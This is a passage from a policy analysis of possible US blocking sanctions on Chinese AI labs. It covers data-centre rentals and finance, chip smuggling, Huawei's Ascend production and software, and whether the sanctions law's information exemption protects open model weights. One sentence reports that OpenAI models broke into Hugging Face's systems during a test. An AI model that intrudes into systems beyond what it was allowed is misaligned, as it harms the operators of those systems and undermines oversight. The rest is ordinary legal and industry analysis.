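One advantage of blocking sanctions is that they would have firmer legal ground than BIS's rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. BIS's authority comes from a law about exports, and a company that rents out computing power doesn't export anything to its customer. BIS used to accept this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the firm sees doubt about whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it.

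BIS has a stronger claim where it controls the chips themselves, because it can use an export licence to limit whom the buyer may serve, among other conditions. But most chips that went to Malaysia before November needed no licence, so BIS could not set conditions that way. A company that rents out chips and wants to challenge the rule would do best to start with those shipments.

Blocking sanctions avoid this problem because they cover services expressly. Oracle rents out chips at Batam in Indonesia, and whether its service counts as an export would be irrelevant if its customer were blocked. It would have to stop. (Oracle already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern.)

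However, the sanctions would not bind everyone the export rule binds. DayOne's data centres in Johor must follow BIS rules because they contain American chips. A designation restricts dealings that involve US persons or dollar payments, and a foreign company does not come under it merely by owning American chips. If DayOne is not a US person, it could in principle keep serving a blocked lab for payment in ringgit, with no American staff involved, unless Washington threatened secondary sanctions. Bridge would find this harder, because its American backer generally could not approve or support the contract.

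Blocking also applies to rentals of any size, whereas the export rule would let a landlord rent a lab 500 H100s without a licence, and several unconnected landlords could each do the same. Such small clusters would be of little use for training a frontier model, but a lab could use them to test ideas or serve customers outside China. A designated lab could not lawfully rent even one server from an American company, nor could it use the recommender exception or a data centre in Virginia. These restrictions would matter most to labs with many foreign users, such as MiniMax, because nearby servers can answer those users faster than servers in China.

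The largest effect would probably come through finance. The Business Times, citing a report by the investment bank Natixis, says borrowers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in South-east Asia since 2023. Banks from the region supplied 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent, and Natixis could not identify the rest. Loan contracts commonly forbid a borrower to repay with money earned from sanctioned customers. An operator with a blocked tenant could therefore default without missing a payment. Its dollar instalments would also pass through New York, where banks might ask about the source of the money.

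Insurers would react similarly. An American insurer could not provide coverage that benefits a blocked lab, and many foreign insurers' policies exclude claims whose payment would expose the insurer to sanctions. Lenders seldom let a borrower run hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment without insurance, so losing coverage could force the landlord to stop renting to the lab.

The owners of these data centres can hardly afford to resist. Natixis cites an estimate that the owner of a cluster of B200 chips bought mostly with debt must rent the cluster out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. Lenders were already nervous before any designation. After the November rule, bankers began to reconsider a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use.

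Empty data centres could also help a blocked lab, because landlords who have just lost their Chinese tenants may be desperate enough to accept it. Some lenders also have less to fear from Washington. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a single ByteDance loan to finance data centres in the region. The larger banks would be cautious about a blocked lab, as they were about Russian customers, but a small bank with no American business might not be. The landlords would still have to buy their next chips from Nvidia, which would have strong reason to refuse them.

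A designation would also change who enforces the restrictions. BIS is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, which has been slow to act, whereas OFAC belongs to Bessent's Treasury, which helped write the November rule. Sanctions would let the Treasury directly pursue banks and the companies that rent out the chips, as far as their ties to the US financial system allowed. Trump could restrain either department if he wanted to protect Nvidia's sales or his relations with Beijing.

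### Smugglers and chips already in China

Sanctions would add much less to the risks of smuggling. Secretly shipping Nvidia chips to China is already a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Supplying a blocked lab would be another offence with a similar maximum sentence. The second charge would do little to deter a smuggler, because it matters only if he is caught, and he would then already face the first.

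Intermediaries who don't think of themselves as smugglers are a better target. A freight company in Kuala Lumpur or a bank in Hong Kong might handle a shipment of "computer parts" without asking many questions. Putting a lab on OFAC's list would encourage such companies to find out who the buyer was. But few smuggled shipments carry a lab's name. The chips pass from one shell company to another, and the final seller in China may not know where they came from. That last sale is between two Chinese companies in renminbi, and sanctions don't directly reach either of them.

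Chips that a lab already has in China would stay there and keep working. OFAC could declare them blocked property but couldn't seize or disable them there. Nvidia would have to refuse repairs and technical support, but smuggled chips generally come without either, and Chinese workshops already repair them. Over several years, some of the lab's chips would break down and the rest would become outdated.

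A lab can also rent chips inside China. Alibaba reportedly lets Moonshot use roughly 20,000 of its Nvidia chips. If those chips are in China, designating Moonshot would not oblige Alibaba to withdraw them, though it might do so to protect its American business. A smaller Chinese cloud company with smuggled H100s would have less to lose and could probably charge Moonshot more.

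## Could Chinese-made chips carry frontier training?

From 2027, Chinese-made chips could probably support frontier training for one or two favoured labs, but not for all of China's labs at once. The main obstacles are a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production, and software much less mature than Nvidia's, which hampers training. Designating a lab would have little effect on the supply of these chips, because Huawei and its suppliers, rather than the labs, buy the foreign machines and materials used to make them, and export controls already cover most of those purchases.

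### What limits production

Huawei's Ascend series is the leading line of Chinese AI chips. An Ascend combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the logic dies for the newest Ascends.

SMIC cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government doesn't let their only maker, ASML, sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

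Larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70 percent good dies for a small phone chip would yield only about 12 percent for a die six times as large. That is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in this year's Ascend 950 than in last year's 910C, even though this lowered the new chip's specified performance. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised its yield of good Ascend dies from 20 to 40 percent in a year.

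Even at a 40 percent yield, SMIC could make enough chips. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 32 would be good, enough for 16 two-die chips. Huawei would then need about 7,800 wafers a month to make 1.5 million chips a year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, though phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for it. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected that stock to run out by mid-2026.

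Memory is scarcer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. The United States banned its export to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the ban's announcement and enforcement. The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest this year.

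CXMT is the best domestic hope. It makes ordinary memory at scale but is only starting on HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that only 20 to 30 percent of its newest HBM works, against about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT plans to start limited production by the end of 2026 and expand it in 2027. It may have little commercial reason to hurry, since it earned a gross margin of about 85 percent in the first half of the year, mostly on ordinary memory.

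The shortage has made Chinese chips more expensive. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in September that Chinese makers had raised prices for new AI chips by as much as 50 percent in two months as memory costs rose.

### What export controls cover and a designation would not

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. Separate rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies and restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The large exception is CXMT, which the administration has held off adding to the Entity List.

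Chip designers also need software to lay out billions of transistors and check the design before manufacture. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate that market along with Germany's Siemens. The Entity List has cut Huawei off from new versions of their software. In 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, an older generation than the Ascend's. Huawei has nevertheless kept designing more advanced chips. The US government halted sales of such software to all of China in May 2025 but lifted the ban in July.

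The controls on machines have more gaps. In 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced chip plants, while foreign competitors only had to withdraw their American staff. By early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades, but Goujon and colleagues found that both still allowed servicing of machines already in Chinese plants. According to Patel and colleagues, Japanese and Dutch controls on new machines often follow the American ones after six months or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT could still buy Japanese machines for the vertical wiring inside HBM.

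If OFAC designated DeepSeek, ASML could keep servicing machines at SMIC, SMIC could keep making dies for Huawei, and Huawei could keep selling the finished chips to DeepSeek for renminbi. A threat of secondary sanctions would also worry Huawei less than it would worry Alibaba, because Huawei has already lost most of its American suppliers.

Washington could do far more damage by blocking SMIC or CXMT itself. ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American parts and banks, and would probably withdraw their engineers. But blocking CXMT would also affect buyers in many countries, because it is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and supplies are already tight.

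### How much computing power China produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power Chinese companies produce, which suggests a Chinese total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon, Alibaba and several smaller designers make the rest.

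Huawei's total has three parts:

- About 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, worth some 380,000 H100s, probably use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.
- About 430,000 older 910Cs, worth some 340,000 H100s, use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- About 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, worth some 160,000 H100s, use faster memory. Chinese suppliers provide it for about 240,000 of these chips, and smugglers provide the rest.

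This estimate implies that about 43 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

Estimates for 2025 vary much more. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former US official who supports the export controls, cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all Chinese makers. He assumes 400,000 for Huawei alone in his middle case and 800,000 in a high one.

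| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese makers | 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| McGuire, Huawei, middle case | 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei | 2025 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia | 2025 | 4.5 million | 9 million |
| McGuire, Huawei, middle case | 2026 | 1 million | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
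| Epoch AI, Nvidia | 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Only the last two conversions are Epoch AI's. The others are approximate and use ratios of 0.79 H100s per 910C, 0.5 per 950 and 2.3 per Nvidia Blackwell.

One reason for the spread is that some sources count dies and others count finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected up to 1 million dies in 2025, but a 910C uses two dies, so that is only about 500,000 chips. The Commerce Department may also have counted only what Chinese factories could make, which would leave out Ascends with dies from TSMC. McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but Patel and colleagues, whom SemiAnalysis published, put 2025 at 805,000. They give a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, for the number of chips that CXMT's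 memory could support in 2026.

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 chip production differ mainly over memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's estimate is higher largely because Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models.

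A single lab needs only a small part of these totals. Chinese media calculate that training a model with 2 trillion parameters takes the computing power of 30,000 H100s, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. They equate that to 30,000 Ascend 950s, which looks too low. By Epoch AI's measure, it would take about 60,000, nearly a fifth of this year's 950DTs. Huawei could supply that many to one lab, but other customers would have to wait.

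### Why training is harder than answering users

Inference, which means running a trained model, splits easily into separate jobs. Each group of chips holds one copy of the model and answers some of the users. If a chip fails, only its group stops.

In training, thousands of chips work on the same copy of the model. Each processes part of the data, and all must exchange results after every step before any can continue, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Failures are common even on Nvidia's hardware. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

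The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text and code. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, usually with fewer chips. A lab can therefore truthfully claim to have trained a model on Ascends even if it used them only for post-training and ran most of the computation on Nvidia chips.

Half of the Ascend chips that Huawei is making this year are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950DT is better suited to training because it has faster memory.

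Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, against 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack, but uses nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware. A new system will link 8,192. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in a network that large a full-speed connection, so software has to keep the busiest traffic between neighbouring chips.

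### CUDA, CANN and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools and ready-made routines for its chips. Most AI engineers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. When a model multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that does the calculation on the chip. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning these kernels, along with libraries that move data between chips.

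Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN. An add-on to PyTorch sends each operation to a CANN kernel, so a simple model may run on an Ascend chip after a few changes. When a CANN kernel is slow, lacks a feature or gives slightly different numbers, engineers have to find the fault and often write a new kernel. Frontier labs have more of this work than most developers because they write many of their own kernels to get the most out of Nvidia's chips.

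Even inference needs separate software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. This version replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek has done much of the conversion work itself. It has adapted its libraries for arithmetic and communication between chips to the Ascend 950, and it writes kernels in TileLang, a language that compiles for either company's hardware. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, relays a report that every TileLang kernel DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. However, Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that DeepSeek measured its communication library's performance on a hand-tuned experimental setup.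 Good results for individual parts do not prove that a full training run would work.

DeepSeek has published this code, so the next lab to switch would have less work to do. A lab that used both Nvidia and Huawei chips would still have to test and maintain two versions of its software, though a forced move to Ascend would end that duplication.

### What Chinese chips have actually trained

In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a single training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported at the time that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed these accounts.

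Other companies say they have succeeded. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, claims to train its Spark models entirely on Huawei's chips. Z.ai said the same of an image model it released in January 2026. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business's *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Ant Group reported in 2025 that cheaper hardware had cut its training costs by about a fifth, but it mixed Chinese chips with others, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese chips alone.

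Outsiders can test these models if the companies have published the weights, but they can't tell from the weights which chips were used for training. The claims therefore depend on the honesty of the companies, some of which want to please Beijing or sell Huawei's products. The claims are still plausible, because a company can train a capable model on weaker chips if it accepts more cost and delay. But Z.ai has reportedly postponed new models despite having a large cluster of Chinese chips, which suggests that such chips can't yet do everything a lab needs.

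DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the most disputed case. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had verified that one of the model's techniques for dividing work among processors works on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but this doesn't establish which chips trained the model. aiproem's newsletter article *Part 2* reports that Huawei claimed its chips had done part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version, but that DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it had used. An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not learn how the official got this information.

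There is better evidence for post-training. A team that included Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train the larger V4-Pro, updating all 1.6 trillion of its parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports this based on a post by the Shenzhen government. The technical paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of the V4 models on Ascend, which gives other engineers something to check. But 1,000 chips are far fewer than pre-training a model of that size would need.

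The evidence for inference is stronger still. TrendForce says that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers supported V4 on the day of its release, which only Nvidia had done for earlier models. DeepSeek now serves V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s and has published a version of its inference software, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Anyone with the hardware can test the code, but DeepSeek's claim that each chip earns 118 yuan an hour is harder to check.

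DeepSeek's next major model, V5, will be the real test of whether Chinese-made chips can carry frontier training. Industry sources say DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026), and Li (2026) expects training on the Ascend 950 in 2027. A Bloomberg report cited by Outlook Business partly contradicts this. It describes an order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek intends to use for running models, with no current plan to train on them. The order is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026 and could take more than a year to fill.

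### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

Those who think restrictions backfire can cite Chinese buyers' shift toward domestic chips since Nvidia's supply became unreliable. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's was 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by United Daily News. Huawei's Eric Xu has since claimed that his company outsells Nvidia there. He concedes that Huawei's chips are weaker but argues that Chinese customers can count on getting them, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports. Alibaba is also relying on its own chips to soften the effect of the November rental rule, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

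The argument is strongest for software. Labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to find faults in CANN and help Huawei fix them, and each improvement makes Ascend more attractive to the next lab. Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions in designing future chips. Foreign toolmakers similarly argue that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on their machines would quickly take over servicing them.

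Others argue that China can't make enough chips, however badly its labs want them. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing output. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. On this view, the controls have deprived China of far more chips than they have encouraged it to make.

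The two arguments are partly about different things. Labs can rewrite software in months if they have to, whereas CXMT needs years to build memory plants and improve its yields. Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so the restrictions can't explain all of the progress. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, presents recent advances as a response to pressure and notes that Huawei has moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. An earlier launch won't help much if Huawei can't get enough memory to make the chip in volume.

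Comparisons with Nvidia can also understate a particular Chinese lab's position, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and the lab needs only enough chips for its own models. Huawei reportedly plans to allocate most of its Ascend 960DTs to DeepSeek. Moonshot would have a strong reason to ask Huawei for similar treatment if OFAC designated it, but its chips would have to come out of the supply for DeepSeek or another Chinese customer.

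## What can sanctions do about published research, code and model weights?

Sanctions can do little about published research. A designated lab could keep reading papers, downloading open code and building on other developers' open weights. The US government could not recall weights the lab had already released. It could stop Americans from buying the lab's services, and might be able to stop them from using the lab's published models. No court appears to have ruled on whether sanctions law covers model weights.

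### What a designated lab could still use

An American university that posts a paper on a new training method online isn't providing a service to any particular reader, so it has no transaction to stop if an engineer at a designated lab reads it. The same is true of open-source code such as PyTorch. The lab would lose its GitHub and Hugging Face accounts, but its engineers could get the same files from a Chinese mirror and would already have copies of most of what they use every day.

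Some American developers ask users to identify themselves and accept a licence before downloading a model. They would probably refuse a designated lab, but the lab could still download the weights once somebody else had reposted them.

Chinese labs also learn a good deal from one another. Moonshot based the design of its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on one that DeepSeek had published. Designating one lab would not stop the others from publishing, but Beijing might stop them. It is reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If Chinese labs published less as a result, they could learn less from one another.

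Released weights are just as hard to withdraw from users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, as Uren describes. If OFAC had designated Z.ai the day before, the model would have worked just as well, but it would have been unclear whether Hugging Face could lawfully use it.

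### The exemption for information

Most blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In 1988 Congress added an exemption to protect trade in books, films and similar works. The text on OFAC's website bars the president from restricting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whether commercial or not and in any format. Its examples range from publications and photographs to CD-ROMs and news feeds, and the list is not exhaustive.

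The October designations were made under PAIPA, the trade-secrets law, whose blocking measure draws on IEEPA powers, so the exemption should apply there too. OFAC's rules for sanctions over cyberattacks are less clear. The Federal Register (2022) notice that reissued them lists exemptions for personal communications, intelligence work and some NASA activities, but none for informational materials. Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* noted the same omission in the original rules.

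But an agency can't cancel an exemption that Congress wrote into the statute. According to *OFAC Russia FAQ 503*, an entry in the TURBOFAC sanctions law database, OFAC has accepted this for IEEPA's travel exemption, which the early cyber rules also left out.

The exemption does not cover exports of material that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. This limit seldom affects published software, which is generally outside export controls. BIS took the same approach to AI models in a January 2025 rule, which it abandoned a few months later. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule controlled closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no open-weight ones. An American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it, so the limit would not apply.

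### Finished works and work made to order

OFAC reads the exemption as covering only finished works. Its standard wording, which FindLaw reproduces from one sanctions programme, excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. An American may therefore buy an Iranian novel but may not commission one or help the author rewrite it. OFAC's rules also typically forbid Americans to market a blocked author's work, pay an advance for an unfinished one, or pay royalties on changes an American made.

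By this test, a file of weights is a finished work, but an answer from a lab's paid service is not, because the lab's servers generate each answer after the customer asks for it. A model that the lab trained to a customer's specification would also be made to order.

In 2003 OFAC told the IEEE, an American engineering society, that it could publish papers by Iranian authors but needed a licence to edit them. After publishers protested, OFAC decided in 2004 that the society's peer review and editing did not need one. A conference that received a paper from a designated lab could cite that decision, though its lawyers might still want OFAC's approval. An American who helped the lab write the paper would have a much weaker case, since he would be helping to create a new work.

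### How courts applied the exemption to TikTok

In August 2020 President Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance. The Commerce Department then listed five kinds of business transaction it would prohibit, such as offering the app for download or hosting its data. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that these prohibitions would effectively ban TikTok in the United States.

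When a group of TikTok creators sued, the government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos themselves. A Pennsylvania court rejected this argument. ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* quotes the court's finding that the government had ignored the word "indirectly". Without the services, Americans could not have used TikTok to exchange videos.

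Judge Carl Nichols in Washington reached the same result by looking at the government's aims, which included keeping Americans' data from going to China and keeping Chinese propaganda out. The government had defined the data as "text, images, video, and audio", and Nichols concluded that it was trying to control the flow of informational materials (quoted in Goldman 2020, *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order*). He also refused to read an exception for cyber-espionage into the law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*.

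These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court reviewed them before President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. Congress later passed its own law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA, so Congress could restrict Chinese models too, subject to the constitutional protection of free speech.

The TikTok rulings would help a lab's American users most if the US government acted against Chinese models as a whole. Officials have floated a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial dealings in these models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Like the TikTok orders, such a declaration would aim to keep foreign material out of the country.

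Designating Moonshot for theft would be easier to defend. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* reports that Bessent said the administration supports open-source models but can sanction foreign companies that steal from American ones. The government could argue that it was punishing Moonshot's conduct and that any effect on the company's published models was incidental. But if Americans had to stop downloading the models, a court might well treat that as an indirect restriction.

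### Software that nobody owns

A second defence comes from a cryptocurrency case. Tornado Cash is software that pools many users' coins and lets them withdraw the same amounts to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. OFAC designated it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds, and six users sued.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the users. IEEPA lets the government block "property", and Judge Willett, writing for the court, held that property must be something a person can own. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over at least 20 of the programs. After that nobody could change or delete those programs, or keep anyone from using them, so nobody owned them.

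The lower court had ruled for the Treasury, comparing the programs to a vending machine that makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine, unlike the programs, has an owner who can unplug it. He also rejected the argument that the programs were services. Because no human effort went into each transaction, he considered them tools that a person could use to provide a service.

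The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The Fifth Circuit's ruling against the sanctions binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, the law firm BCLP doubts that the ruling would protect software that someone still partly controls.

### Are model weights property, and are they information?

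To stop Americans from using a designated lab's weights, the government would have to show both that the weights are the lab's property and that the exemption for information does not cover them.

The government's best argument on property is copyright. Willett accepted that copyrights are property, and most labs release their weights under a licence, as a copyright owner would. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, required very large commercial users to display the model's name. A lab that can sue people who break its licence has kept a right that the creators of Tornado Cash gave up.

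The user can reply that copyright may not cover the weights, because American copyright protects only human authorship and an automatic process sets the numbers in a model. Publishing the weights also ends any claim that they are a trade secret. A lab can switch off its own paid service but not a copy on somebody else's computer.

On whether weights count as information, the government can argue that they are more like a machine than a book, because people use them rather than read them. It could cite a Justice Department rule on sales of sensitive personal data. The rule's definition, in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, is limited to "expressive material" and expressly excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The government could argue that this exclusion describes weights, since few people would call 2.8 trillion numbers expressive.

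But an agency set that limit, whereas the statute covers "any information". When Congress broadened the exemption in 1994, it included CD-ROMs, which often held software. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials* notes that OFAC excludes whole categories of material although the statute sets no such limit. Courts now have less reason to accept such exclusions. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to agencies, and Willett relied on that decision in *Van Loon*.

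The user seems to have the better argument that sanctions don't prohibit a simple download. OFAC has taken a similar position. After it designated Tornado Cash, it told Americans they could still interact with the project's open-source code, as long as they did not use its pooling and transaction functions.

### A download, a support contract and a resale

Suppose a software company in Chicago downloads a designated lab's model weights for free from a site the lab does not run, pays the lab $50,000 for technical support, and sells its own customers access to the model.

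The download is probably lawful, but the law is unsettled. The company could rely on the exemption and on *Van Loon*, though a court in Chicago would not have to follow that ruling. Downloading from the lab's own website would be riskier, because the government could treat that as receiving a service from a blocked party.

Paying for support is clearly forbidden. The Federal Register notice on the cyber sanctions, for instance, bars Americans from giving a blocked party funds and from receiving its services. Free support would still break the ban on receiving services. The exemption does not cover this advice, which does not exist until the company asks for it. The company could instead hire an unconnected American consultant, who would know the model less well but could study the same weights.

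Whether a company can legally sell access to the model is unsettled, and doing so is riskier than downloading it. The exemption covers commercial trade, so profit alone is not a problem. But the company is selling the use of the model on its servers, not a copy of a finished work, and the government could argue that every sale is a dealing in the lab's property.

Customising the model first would add another risk, because OFAC's exemption does not cover the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of a work. The company could argue that this exclusion is meant for Americans who improve a work on a restricted party's behalf. Both examples in the Justice Department's similar rule involve Americans who prepare data to sell to such a party, whereas the Chicago company would be serving its own customers.

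If the lab's licence requires a share of the revenue, the company could not lawfully pay the royalty on its customised version, and it might lose its right to use the model if it didn't pay. Sending bug fixes to the lab is also risky, because unpaid work for a blocked party is still a service. Posting the fixes publicly would be safer.

A start-up might accept these risks. A bank or a large cloud company would probably drop the model until OFAC clarified the law, even if its lawyers expected to win in court. OFAC could remove most of the doubt with a page of guidance or a general licence, and American industry would press it to do so. When officials discussed restricting Chinese models in July, 179 AI companies signed a letter against it and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, according to Just Security, though Anthropic did not sign.

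### What openness does not supply

Running a model still requires expensive hardware even when its weights are free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so just loading the model takes about 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Training a successor takes far more. Steptoe concludes that distillation and open models help Chinese developers catch up quickly and reduce their disadvantage in computing power, but do not eliminate it.

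Published weights bring in little money directly, because anyone may run them without paying the lab. Labs publish them partly to attract customers. According to Uren, a Z.ai product director told ChinaTalk in 2025 that Chinese companies had to be open for people to use their models. A lab can then sell users a faster hosted version or technical help. A designation would end such sales to Americans.

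Weights also don't show how a lab made them. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and a paper but not the training data or the full training code, and Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing parts. Similarly, a designated lab that downloaded an American open model could adapt it or train on its answers, but would not learn how the developer had chosen the data or which experiments had failed. The leading American labs publish even less about their best models, so a lab that relied only on public research would usually be working with older methods.

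### Removing DeepSeek from federal computers

The US government can also reduce demand for a lab's open models by refusing to use them. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek does this for federal civilian agencies. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, but the department did not make it public until October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

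Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products as well as remove them. The removal order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can apply for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) explains. The order doesn't cover national security systems, but the intelligence agencies have had a similar one since December 2025.

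The department's reasons fit DeepSeek's app better than its open weights. It objects that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the authorities could read what federal employees type. But an agency can run the weights on its own servers without sending anything to China. The department also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, but it cites research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

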